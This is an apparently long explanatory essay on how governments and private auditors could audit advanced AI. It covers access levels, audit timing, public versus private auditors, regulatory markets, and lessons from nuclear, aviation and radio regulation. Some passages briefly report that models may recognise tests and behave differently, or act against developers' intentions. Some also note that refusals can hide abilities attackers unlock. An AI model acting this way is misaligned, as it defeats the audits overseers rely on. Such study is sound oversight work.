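# The Role of Government in Auditing Advanced AI

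## What an advanced AI audit is and how a public agency can take part

An AI audit is an assessment of an AI developer, or of one of its models, by someone other than the team responsible for it. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models and know far more about them than anyone outside does. The companies publish their own safety reports, but customers, insurers and governments usually can't check them, because much of the evidence is confidential and takes expertise to interpret. An auditor examines that evidence and tells outsiders how far they can rely on the company's account.

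The auditor could be a government agency, a private firm that an agency has picked or approved, or a firm that the developer hires. The best choice depends on the type of audit and the part of the work involved.

Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, points out that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "red-teaming" and "assurance" interchangeably, even for work with different aims. Red-teaming, for instance, means attacking a system to find its faults. Some red teams look for harms nobody has thought of, which requires a wide range of testers working with few restrictions. Others check whether a particular safeguard works, which requires specialists and a fixed protocol.

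Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "audit" only for rigorous third-party checks against a company's claims or a set of standards, made with deep access to non-public information. By that definition, AI auditing had barely begun when they wrote. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, also include exploratory tests, inspections and monitoring. This broader definition is more useful for discussing government's role, because public testers often explore what a model can do before there is a standard to judge it against.

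### What the auditor looks at

Stein and colleagues distinguish three scopes of audit. In a governance audit, the auditor examines how the company manages risk, including who approves a release, what level of danger would stop one, and what happens in an emergency. The auditor works mostly from documents, using methods drawn largely from older industries. A security audit examines how the company protects its models and data against theft and tampering, from network defences to the locks on the building. A thief's main target is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who copies them has the model.

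A model audit assesses what a model can do and what it tends to do. A simple method is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, a well-known example, covers 57 subjects from mathematics to law. In adversarial tests, which are harder, testers try to provoke harmful behaviour, sometimes through the ordinary interface and sometimes with extra software and a view of the model's internals. Audits can also include studies of the model's effects on people, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

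An audit that finds no problems in one scope can mislead readers about the others. For example, a model may pass every test while the company serves customers a different version or runs a more dangerous one internally. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for this mistake of treating a part as the whole.

### Developing, collecting, judging

Stein and colleagues divide an audit of any scope into developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging it. For a benchmark, developing the audit means deciding what it is for and choosing or writing questions that measure this. Collecting evidence means putting the questions into a usable format, connecting them to the model and running them, which can take a lot of engineering. Judging the evidence means reading the scores, deciding whether more tests or changes by the company are needed, and writing the report.

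One organisation doesn't have to do all of this. An agency could write the questions and have a private laboratory run them, or it could let others do both and judge the results itself. Publishing the results and punishing a company that fails are also separate tasks, which Stein and colleagues place after the audit.

Someone may also have to check that the auditor did competent and honest work. In American accounting, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this. It is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The board sets auditing standards, registers and inspects audit firms, and disciplines them for misconduct. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

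### How far inside the model the auditor can see

What an auditor can find depends heavily on how much access the company gives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines the usual software-testing terms for AI. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it assigned to each word it produced. White-box access is full access, which lets the auditor examine the weights, the activations (the values that pass through the network as it works) and the gradients (which show how small changes would alter the result), and fine-tune, or retrain, the model.

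If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in ten thousand attempts, a black-box tester who tries a thousand times will probably never see it. A tester with access to the model's probabilities can estimate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear. A tester with white-box access can also alter the model's internal state, or fine-tune the model to find out whether it has an ability masked by its trained refusals.

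With deeper access, an auditor could also leak more. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that word probabilities alone can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and that white-box access might let someone reconstruct some of the weights. One compromise is what Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, in which the auditor can run almost any procedure on the model through the company's servers but can't copy the weights.

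*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system. An auditor can put the same query to an AI system repeatedly, which is hardly possible with a firm's human recruiters. The paper also treats the results as a guaranteed guide to how the system would behave in practice, which is too strong, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Charnock and colleagues note that the testing organisation Apollo Research raised this concern about the low rates of deception it measured in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

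Some of the most useful evidence is outside the model. Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for access to training data, source code, documentation and the company's own test results. This access gives an auditor nearly everything needed for a governance audit.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as white-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues classify access to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as grey-box, while Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor had access to, because the label alone doesn't make this clear.

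### When in a model's life an audit can fall

Developing, collecting and judging are stages of the auditor's own work, and an auditor can go through all of them at any point in a model's life.

Before training there is no model to test, but the auditor can examine the company's plan, including what abilities it expects the model to have and whether its security is good enough for such a model. The next opportunity for an audit is before internal use, when the company's own staff start working with the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), from the nonprofit testing group METR, argues that serious danger can already arise at this stage, because insiders could misuse the model, the model could act against its developers' intentions, and thieves could steal its unreleased weights. An audit just before public launch would be too late to prevent these harms.

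Much outside testing happens shortly before release and is often hurried. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat those that went wrong. The drawback of a longer window is that developers keep changing the model, so the version they release may differ from the one the auditor tested.

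After release, an auditor can study the product that people use. Without special access, though, the product's filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and query limits can leave too little data for sound statistics. Some harm may also have occurred before the audit begins.

Audits need repeating because developers keep updating their systems. Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, carry out a new review after a major training run, a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for behaviour that shifts from day to day. A certificate would lapse, or at least drop to a lower grade, once the facts behind it had changed.

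### What a public agency can do

The most demanding role for an agency is to audit directly, using its own staff to test the model or inspect the company. Government staff can insist on evidence that a company might refuse a private firm, are better suited to handle information that bears on national security, and learn things that help the agency write better rules later. But the agency has to recruit and keep people who can do this work. Some governments test advanced AI models through AI safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department.

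An agency can instead appoint a private firm, university or nonprofit to do the audit. This prevents the company from choosing a lenient auditor and gives the agency access to specialists it might not be able to hire. However, tendering takes time, and the appointed auditor may lack a public body's legal powers or security clearance.

Accreditation gives the agency a less direct role. The agency decides who is competent and independent enough to work as an auditor, and companies choose from the approved list. If the rules allow it, the agency can also remove auditors from the list. It does not assign auditors to companies, so auditors still have a reason to please their clients.

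Supervision can be combined with either appointment or accreditation. Inspectors review the files of finished audits, repeat some of the tests and penalise careless work. They need a right to see the auditor's papers, and Stein and colleagues would also give public bodies a right to the audited company's information. Without that information, inspectors can do little more than compare an auditor's report with the auditor's own notes.

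The lightest role is to set standards only. The agency specifies what auditors must examine or what companies must achieve, and others do the rest. With a small staff, it can influence every audit in the industry, but it has no way of its own to check whether anyone follows the standards.

An agency can hold several of these roles at once, and the mix can differ for each scope. Stein and colleagues would base the choice mainly on criticality, meaning how severe, uncertain, costly to check and secret the matter is.

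### Four types of auditor

Stein and colleagues describe four types of auditor and use general research on auditing to identify the strengths and weaknesses of each.

| Auditor | Independence | Resources | Competence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | High: the company neither selects nor pays it | Slow to expand | Can build expertise, especially if the public cares about the risk; may lack niche skills | Legal powers; a trusted holder of secret material |
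| Publicly appointed auditor | Potentially high: reappointment depends on quality | Tendering causes delay | Specialists | Less than a public body; may need security clearance |
| Auditee-selected auditor | At risk: leniency may win repeat business | A market can grow quickly | Specialists, in wide variety | Less than a public body; may need security clearance |
| Internal auditor | Low: shares the company's commercial pressures | On hand, but varies with the size of the company | Knows the product best; weaker on its effects outside | Usually the fullest |

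These are ideal types, and most audits in practice will mix them. A publicly appointed firm may also sell consulting to the company it audits, and an official may hope for a job there. Internal auditors gain some independence if they report to the board instead of to management.

Independence also depends on more than who pays and selects the auditor. Bogen also considers who decides which systems the auditor may examine, what questions the auditor may ask and whether the findings are made public. On that view, a government auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show is less independent than the table suggests.

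### One test, several hands

For example, a government institute could develop a test of whether a new model gives dangerous help with cyberattacks, a private firm could collect the evidence, and a regulator could judge it.

The institute's specialists first decide which attackers they are worried about. A model that saves an expert an hour is a smaller problem than one that lets a beginner break into a hospital's network. They build practice networks, cut off from the internet, and set the model tasks of increasing difficulty. Before they have any results, they write down what score would be cause for alarm, as Bogen recommends, so that nobody can change it after seeing them. They keep the tasks from the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them, deliberately or by accident.

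The firm then runs the model on the tasks many times. Ideally it has both the version customers will get and one without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability that an attacker later unlocks. The model's chain of thought can also show whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

The regulator receives the scores and logs and has to interpret them. A finding that doesn't overstate the evidence will be narrow. Brundage and colleagues give an example for the lowest of their four levels of assurance, in which auditors with three weeks and black-box access report "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". These auditors could have missed abilities that only more sophisticated testing would reveal, and they would know nothing about models the company had kept from them. The regulator might accept the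 finding, ask for another round with deeper access, or tell the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

The developer's own staff could also run the tests while someone from the institute watches, or a firm hired by the developer could do everything from the first task to the final report. An oversight body could later check the work by rerunning a sample of the tests. Splitting the steps creates a weak point at each handover. A regulator who receives only summary scores can't tell whether the firm tried hard enough to draw out the model's ability, so the regulator needs the right to examine the logs or the model itself.

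## Arguments for public and for private auditors

### Independence and efficiency

The main argument for public auditors is independence, and for private ones it is efficiency. Stein and colleagues consider an audit effective if it assesses the relevant benefits and harms accurately while keeping cost and delay low. These aims can conflict. An auditor that the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be. A government agency loses no income when it fails a model, but it can't hire, adapt or expand as fast as a market of private firms.

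A private auditor's conflict of interest is worse when it has few clients. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large companies. Few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an auditor specialising in those models would be in a similar position. It could protect itself by also taking on work for clients other than those developers.

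Public auditors aren't automatically independent either. Their staff may hope for a later job in the industry, and Stein and colleagues also mention politicisation and corruption. If voters lose interest in the risk, a public agency may lose its backing.

Both kinds of auditor can be improved. Brundage and colleagues propose requiring private auditors to disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. Stein and colleagues suggest that a public agency could respond faster if it kept a pool of accredited outside experts with contracts agreed in advance. The choice between public and private auditors then depends on how much independence a particular audit needs, and how much speed and skill would be lost to get it.

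### Fitting the arrangement to the task

Stein and colleagues approach this question with a theory from the economics of organisations. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources so well. The answer that developed from this work is that using a market has its own costs, because buyers and sellers have to find each other, write contracts and enforce them. When these transaction costs are high, a company may do better to make something itself than to buy it.

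Many business relationships, including franchises, joint ventures and long-term subcontracting, are neither simple purchases nor part of a single firm. Ménard (2004) studies these "hybrids" in *The Economics of Hybrid Organizations*. The partners remain legally separate but share some resources and decisions. Airlines in an alliance, for example, may coordinate schedules and frequent-flyer programmes without merging.

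Ménard starts from his fellow economist Oliver Williamson's alignment principle, which holds that people try to reduce transaction costs by choosing an arrangement that fits the transaction. Two features of the transaction are especially important. The first is how far the partners have made specific investments, such as equipment or training that would be worth much less outside the relationship. A partner who has made such an investment can't easily leave, and others may exploit this, so the partners need tighter control. The second is uncertainty. When it has serious consequences, opportunism becomes a bigger risk and coordination tends to become more centralised. When uncertainty is mild and the investments are easy to repurpose, a contract may be enough. For example, vegetable growers who supply a labelled brand of tomato but can switch to other crops tend to have an arrangement close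 to an ordinary market.

In a later review, *Hybrids*, Ménard (2021) adds that some hybrids rely on an independent third party to monitor their members. This third party can be private, or it can be public or semi-public, like the organisations that certify the origin and quality of European food. This is the part of the theory closest to auditing.

Stein and colleagues turn the theory into a set of "demand-side factors", the features of the industry and the audit that determine what kind of auditor is needed. Uncertainty in the theory becomes uncertainty about the risk being audited. Transaction costs become three factors. One is the potential harm to outsiders, which is the reason for having an audit. The other two, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information, make the audit difficult. Specific investments become the specialised skills that auditors need. Stein and colleagues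 also add public concern about the risk and the size and concentration of the market, because the economic theory largely leaves out power.

Ménard's theory doesn't transfer perfectly to auditing. The partners Ménard describes enter an arrangement for their own benefit and can usually leave it. A mandatory audit mainly protects people outside the deal, so there is less reason to expect companies and auditors to settle on an arrangement that works for those people. Stein and colleagues also treat specialised investments differently. For Ménard, these are the main reason for tighter control, while Stein and colleagues mostly ask who can supply scarce skills, which often favours private firms. They acknowledge that they assume, rather than measure, that a good fit produces effective audits. The theory offers a sensible list of factors to consider, but each needs its own argument.

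### What makes an audit critical

Criticality has four parts, and each is a reason for a more independent auditor, though not always for a government one.

**Harm to outsiders.** If a faulty product harms only its buyer, the buyer has a reason to pay for a good audit. But an AI model can also harm people who never bought it, for example by helping someone attack a power grid. The developer and its customers don't bear all of that harm, so they will probably pay for less scrutiny than the public needs. A public auditor answers, at least indirectly, to the people at risk. This argument is stronger when the potential harm is worse, and Stein and colleagues describe scenarios for advanced AI that range from fairly low harm to catastrophe.

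Stein and colleagues would let companies choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. When engineers know how a product fails, a standard can list the necessary tests, and an auditor who skips one is easy to catch. But if experts disagree about which tests matter, the auditor has to use judgement and can defend almost any verdict.

Uncertainty is also a reason for government to learn by doing. Private organisations may keep what they discover to themselves, as oil companies did with their research on climate change. A public body with its own access can turn findings into guidelines that everyone can use. According to Stein and colleagues, this kind of learning later allowed private auditors in aviation and life sciences to take on work that public bodies had done. The argument for public auditing is therefore stronger early in a technology's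 life. Even then, having several auditors try different methods has some value, because a single agency might settle on the wrong test.

An automated benchmark takes little work to rerun, so an oversight body can easily check someone else's result. Adversarial tests take much more work. An auditor working for a fixed fee can save money by trying less hard, and a reader of the report may not notice, since a weak search and a safe model can both lead to a finding of "no danger". Labor-intensive checks may also require inspectors to enter the company's offices or systems, which a public body's legal powers can help with. But expensive audits also use up a public agency's budget.

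An audit can expose sensitive information, such as trade secrets or, worse, a working method for misusing the model. Each additional organisation that holds this information could leak it. Public bodies have an advantage as trusted holders of secrets, which matters most when the information bears on national security.

Harm to outsiders and uncertainty are mainly reasons for auditors to be independent, which a private firm appointed by an agency could also be. High checking costs and secrecy are better reasons to use the government's own staff, because legal powers and security clearances then matter. Stein and colleagues accept either a public body or a publicly appointed auditor for critical work, so their argument doesn't require government staff to do it.

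### The number of audits

The need for many audits is a reason to use private auditors. An agency with enough staff to examine five models a year closely would need many more people to do the same for five hundred. Without them, it would have to make companies wait or examine each model less thoroughly. Private firms can enter the market as demand grows, and audit fees pay for the extra capacity.

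Stein and colleagues describe the future volume of advanced AI audits as highly uncertain. Training the most capable models costs so much that few companies can do it, which keeps the number of audits down. But each company releases many updates, and the law could require a new audit for each important one.

When few companies build advanced models, a public agency has a better chance of keeping up, while private auditors have too few clients to compete properly or to risk offending one. If many more companies start building these models, private auditing will become both more necessary and easier to keep independent. A large number of critical audits would be difficult to handle, because the agency would have to grow quickly or appoint outside auditors it trusts with sensitive work.

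### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a much larger private role. Governments would set the outcomes they want, license private regulators that can achieve them, and require AI companies to hire one. A private regulator could monitor its clients, write rules for them and, with the government's authorisation, fine them. Hadfield is an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Clark works at Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.

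They illustrate the idea with the risk that someone will use an AI model to make a biological weapon. The government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies and when developers must have a contract with one. It sets up an expert group, which assesses applicants against the general principle that their tests must justify high confidence that a model doesn't make it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to produce certain toxins. Licensed firms develop their own tests and compete for the developers' business. The experts keep evaluating the firms and make the requirements more specific as they learn more. A firm that performs badly can lose its licence.

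The proposal is meant to solve two problems. The first is a "technical deficit", meaning that legislators and officials struggle to turn broad aims into technical requirements quickly enough. Many governments have left the details to private standards organisations, where engineers from the companies that will use the standards do much of the drafting. This creates the second problem, a "democratic deficit". Leaving the drafting to engineers works for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that the goal is to prevent explosions, but what counts as a fair hiring algorithm is a political question. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, governments would decide such questions, and private firms would compete to find the best way of meeting the goals that governments set.

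The main argument for a market of private regulators is innovation. Hadfield and Clark expect profits to attract engineers and investors to inventing better tests. They doubt that a government agency would innovate as well, even if it could hire the same people. A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries, so developers would not have to go through a separate process in each.

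One objection to private regulators is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. They would depend on AI companies for their income, and the companies could switch to whichever regulator was most lenient. Hadfield and Clark reply that regulators would compete on cost and convenience, because the government would set a minimum quality and could revoke the licence of any regulator that fell below it. Competitors would have a reason to expose each other's cheating. The government would also have perhaps five or ten regulators to watch instead of a thousand companies.

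Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulation works only if governments are willing to enforce the rules and pay for oversight. They cite the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. Governments would still need their own technical experts. After a serious accident, legislators might dictate the details, which would undermine the private regulators' authority.

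Hadfield and Clark's reply to the leniency objection also assumes that the government can tell when a regulator is doing badly. This is reasonable for self-driving cars, where officials can compare accident rates among the clients of different regulators. It is much harder to judge regulators on biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence that the tests were good. Hadfield and Clark themselves point out that there are still no operational standards for whether an AI system is robust, unbiased or subject to human oversight.

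In their own example, the expert group couldn't measure the outcome, so it would have to judge the firms' methods. To do that well, it would need people who understand the tests about as thoroughly as the firms do. With those people, the government would already have much of the expertise needed to do some of the audits itself. If it lacked that expertise, the cheapest and least demanding firms could win the most business without anyone noticing.

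Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three AI developers may be too few to support several competing regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023), a formal model of regulatory markets, leaves open whether private regulatory start-ups could survive or would come under the AI companies' control. Regulatory markets therefore seem better suited to products with many suppliers and measurable results, such as self-driving cars, than to rare catastrophic risks from a few advanced models.

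### Private auditors under public oversight

Brundage and colleagues also want private organisations to do most of the auditing, but their auditors would check companies against standards, not govern them. They cite speed, expertise, access and the danger of concentrating power. Several of them work for organisations that already test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and that could benefit from this system.

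Supporters of private auditors argue that AI changes too fast for most governments, which have trouble recruiting and keeping specialists. Stein and colleagues share some of this concern, but note that agencies in other industries have built up the expertise they need while competing with companies for staff. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government testers found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which suggests that governments can assemble good teams. It is less clear whether they can assemble enough of them to audit every leading developer continuously.

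The two papers disagree more about access. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits need sustained access to proprietary data and internal processes, and they count this among the difficulties of relying on governments. Stein and colleagues consider access one of government's strengths. Which auditor would get better access probably depends on the law. An agency that can demand documents is better placed than a hired firm. If the agency has to rely on voluntary cooperation, a company may prefer to show its secrets to a contractor bound by a confidentiality agreement than to an official who might later penalise it. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors and security testers under such agreements.

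One argument for private auditors is that leaving all auditing to governments would give them too much power, even if they were fast and competent. Governments already make the rules for AI, enforce them and use AI for national security. If they also did all the auditing, few outsiders could contradict an official account of what a model can do. Private auditors have different incentives and make different mistakes, so they can provide a second opinion.

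This protection is only partial. A government that accredits auditors can pressure them by threatening to withdraw accreditation, and a market with two or three large auditors would also concentrate power. Brundage and colleagues want an overseer modelled on the American accounting board. The overseer, rather than the government, could revoke accreditation, but the government would give final approval to its standards. This would keep ministers at some distance from individual audits while still giving them a say over the rules.

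The two groups agree on a good deal. Robert Trager of Oxford is an author of both papers, although Brundage and colleagues say that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every claim. Neither group supports purely private auditing. Both want public authorities to set standards for auditors' competence and independence, with consequences for poor work. Stein and colleagues would leave governance audits, many security audits and black-box benchmarks to a supervised private market.

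When a model audit deals with critical risks, requires grey-box or white-box access and involves sensitive information, Stein and colleagues want a public body to take part directly, perhaps in a team with appointed experts and senior staff from the developer. Brundage and colleagues see value in government testing but don't want to rely mainly on it. This disagreement may be temporary, because Stein and colleagues base their recommendation on high risk, high uncertainty and a small number of developers, all of which could change.

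### National security and the misuse of access

The case for government testers is clearest when the results affect national security. A report that explains how to make a model help with a chemical weapon is itself dangerous, and an auditor may need classified knowledge to tell whether the model's instructions would work. As Hadfield and Clark recount, a 2023 US executive order directed the secretary of energy to develop tests for nuclear, biological and chemical threats, among others. The new administration rescinded the order in January 2025, but the reason for involving people with such knowledge still applies. If a test reveals an urgent threat, government staff can also alert the security services without first negotiating over who may see the evidence.

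China's government has more direct control. Hadfield and Clark explain that Chinese law requires private companies to maintain an internal Communist Party organisation, which lets the party-state see the technology they are developing and perhaps gives it a growing say in that technology. They suggest that this ability to intervene may help China regulate faster. It also leaves companies with little protection if the state wants their information for other purposes.

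Democratic governments could misuse their access too. An agency that tests how well models find software flaws will learn which model is best at it and how to get around its safeguards. An intelligence service might want to exploit that knowledge and keep it from the developer. Officials could threaten a company with a bad audit for political reasons, or pass its secrets to a favoured competitor. These worries are based more on incentives than on experience, since government testing of advanced AI is still new. But Stein and colleagues raise politicisation and corruption as dangers for public auditors in general, and both are harder to detect when the evidence is secret.

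Some safeguards can reduce the risk without giving up government testing. The agency could accept de facto white-box access, so its staff never hold a copy of the weights. The law could bar the agency from using audit material for intelligence operations or unrelated investigations. Private experts with security clearances could review the work and object if officials misrepresented it. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors publish a redacted report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. If a government agency did the same, the board could at least check whether the public version matched the findings.

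## What nine other industries show about who audits

Governments have already decided who should audit aircraft, nuclear plants and company accounts. Stein and colleagues compared nine such auditing regimes to find out when a public body does the work itself and when it leaves the work to others. An auditing regime is the set of rules and organisations through which outsiders check a company.

### How the comparison works

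The researchers started with sectors that the US, the EU and Britain class as critical infrastructure. They kept those where patents indicated especially fast innovation, and picked a typical product or security system from each. Eight of the nine regimes they studied are American, and cover certification of civil aircraft, authorisation of radio devices, approval of medical software, audits of listed companies' annual reports, risk ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms, which has less of a counterpart in the US. The researchers also briefly compared the American regimes with their European and British versions and found no major differences, although the American rules were slightly looser in most industries.

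The researchers searched Google and asked ChatGPT who oversees each product, and kept the organisations that appeared in both sets of results. They then looked up what each organisation does, using its website first, then federal law, then outside reports such as newspaper articles. For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence, who judges it and who checks the auditor.

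The researchers also rated each regime high, medium or low on the seven demand-side factors. Direct measurements were hard to get, so they used proxies. For example, they couldn't obtain the average price of an audit, which would have been a good measure of the cost of checking.

| Factor | Stand-in | Main cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to outsiders | Impact and likelihood of a related accident in Britain's 2023 National Risk Register | Low: at most moderate impact and under 5% likelihood |
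| Uncertainty about the risk | Pages of ISO standards, and the share of standards still in development | Low: under 2,000 pages and under 50% in development |
| Cost of checking | How invasive the test procedure is | Low: simulations or desk checks; high: experiments in real use |
| Sensitivity of information | Official rules on who may see it | Low: no restriction; high: security checks on top of a legitimate need |
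| Specialised skills | US salary for a comparable job | Low: up to $110,000; high: over $150,000 |
| Public concern | Google News results, 2019–2024 | Low: under 5 million; high: over 15 million |
| Market concentration | Herfindahl-Hirschman Index | Low: up to 500; high: over 1,000 |

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes technical standards for many industries. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. It ranges from near zero, in a market with very many small firms, to 10,000 in a monopoly.

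The researchers calculated each overall score by averaging the ratings, with low counted as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3. The table shows these published scores next to the public body's role in each regime.

| Regime | High / medium / low ratings | Average | Public body's part in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 4 / 2 / 0 | 2.66 | All three steps |
| Aircraft | 3 / 4 / 0 | 2.43 | All three steps |
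| Medical software | 4 / 1 / 2 | 2.29 | All three steps |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2 / 2 / 2 | 2.00 | All three steps |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1.86 | Two steps |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1.86 | Developing standards |
| Ratings of financial securities | 0 / 3 / 3 | 1.50 | Developing standards |
| Company accounts | 0 / 3 / 4 | 1.43 | Developing standards |
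| Radio devices | 1 / 1 / 5 | 1.43 | Developing standards |
| Advanced AI, low case | 0 / 5 / 2 | 1.7 | Not settled |
| Advanced AI, high case | 6 / 1 / 0 | 2.86 | Not settled |

Advanced AI gets a range of scores because many of its ratings depend on how the technology and the industry develop. In the low case, five medium ratings and two low ones give (5 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 7 = 12/7, or about 1.7. In the high case, six high ratings and one medium give (6 × 3 + 1 × 2) / 7 = 20/7, or about 2.86. This range runs from below the score for defence contractors to above the score for nuclear plants, so the scores alone do little to place AI among the other industries. Half of the gap between the two cases comes from harm to outsiders and the sensitivity of information, which are both rated low in the low case and high in the high case.

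To calculate the concentration figure for AI, the researchers assumed that six firms share the market, as they also did for online platforms, with two firms holding 25% each and the other four 12.5% each. The index is then 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,250 + 625 = 1,875, which counts as high. The exact shares make little difference here, because six equal firms would still give about 1,667, and the index can't fall to 1,000 with fewer than ten firms.

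Stein and colleagues' main finding is that the public body tends to be more involved when criticality and market concentration are high. This fits the trade-off between independence and efficiency that they start from. To them, criticality seemed more important than concentration.

### Nuclear cybersecurity

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian reactors. Since 2009, a federal rule has required nuclear plants to protect the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency response. Each plant needs a cybersecurity plan that the NRC has approved.

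Industry plays a large part in developing the audit. The NRC and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry in policy matters, both publish guidance for writing these plans, and both documents list 147 security controls. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026), 54 of the 55 operating plants used the industry's template, which the NRC had reviewed and accepted. The NRC still controls the procedure its inspectors follow.

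Inspectors start collecting evidence about four months before they visit. They first ask for general information about the plant's programme and use the answers to decide which systems to examine. They ask for details of those systems eight weeks before the visit and send any remaining questions on the Friday before it. Under the NRC's *Inspection Procedure 71130 Attachment 10 Cybersecurity* (2026), they are to choose three critical systems, one each from the plant's safety systems, other systems important to safety, and security systems.

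Two NRC inspectors and one outside specialist then spend a week at the plant, touring the facility and interviewing staff. The planned effort is about 70 hours, or about 45 if the plant stages a realistic test of its own defences and the inspectors watch it and accept it as effective. Even without such a test, the company produces much of the evidence itself. It has to monitor its controls, look for vulnerabilities and regularly analyse whether its programme is effective, and the inspectors check that it does.

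The inspectors reach their findings by the fifth day and present them to the plant. NRC staff from headquarters and all four regions then discuss the findings in an internal forum, and the inspecting region can change their severity or overturn them. The NRC issues its report within 45 days. The outside specialist gives advice but can't speak for the agency.

This largely matches the account by Stein and colleagues, who found that all types of auditor help develop the audit, public bodies and the company collect evidence, and public bodies judge it. They didn't list the outside specialists among those collecting evidence, though. These specialists work for a contractor that the NRC hires, so even the most public of the nine regimes relies partly on publicly appointed outsiders. The NRC has 24 qualified cybersecurity inspectors of its own, eight of whom have less than a year's experience.

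The NRC's Office of the Inspector General, which audits the NRC itself, judged the programme sound and able to adapt to new threats, but found unclear guidance and repetitive tasks. It also recommended that the inspection procedure explain how the internal forum works and how it can affect findings. NRC staff agreed only in part, arguing in a July 2026 reply published by the office that the procedure was the wrong place for this because the forum is an internal process. A public auditor can be independent of the company it audits and still not be very open about how it reaches its findings.

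The amount of public auditing can also change without much change in the risk. In 2026 the NRC began inspecting each plant every three years instead of every two, which cuts inspections from 27 a year to 19. It also dropped one of the two contractors from each team. These changes followed a May 2025 executive order directing the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and focus on credible risks. Inspectors had found hundreds of deficiencies since 2022, and it's hard to see which of the seven factors would have predicted a cut of nearly a third in inspections.

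### Aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can put it into service. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies were heavily involved in all three audit steps. The FAA sets the airworthiness standards. The manufacturer does much of the analysis and testing to show that its design meets them, and the agency reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate.

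Checking an aircraft is expensive because it includes on-site inspections and test flights. The information is also sensitive, since export controls cover avionics, the electronic systems on board. Cost and sensitivity are two of aviation's three high ratings. Aviation ranks just below nuclear cybersecurity for public involvement, because third parties help collect some of the evidence. The FAA also lets some of the manufacturers' own employees make checks on its behalf, a practice that drew heavy criticism after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

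Aviation auditors have well-developed standards to work with. The researchers counted about 340 ISO standards for aerospace and only 28 more in development. AI auditors have much less agreement to build on. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses a simulation to test ways of improving AI evaluation, warns that the comparison with aviation is imperfect because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, and because AI's abilities change so quickly that they are hard to audit before release. Civil aviation also requires safety incidents to be reported, and organisations and authorities share what they learn. Certification is therefore only part of what keeps aircraft safe, and copying it alone would leave out the reporting and shared lessons that catch problems later.

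### Radio devices

Phones, wireless routers and many other products emit radio waves, which can interfere with other equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rules for these devices, but private organisations do most of the auditing. A laboratory tests each device, and a private certification body reviews the results and decides whether the device complies.

Public bodies audit the laboratories that test the devices. The FCC's laboratory division manages the authorisation programme, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, runs a programme that accredits testing laboratories. Stein and colleagues attribute this arrangement to the number and variety of devices, which would make it hard for the FCC to test every one, and to the fairly low potential for harm. Laboratories can also check devices without extensive trials.

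The results are easy to repeat, which probably helps. If a laboratory reports that a router's signal is within the legal limit, another laboratory can measure the same router. An overseer can therefore catch bad work with occasional checks, as it could with automated AI benchmarks.

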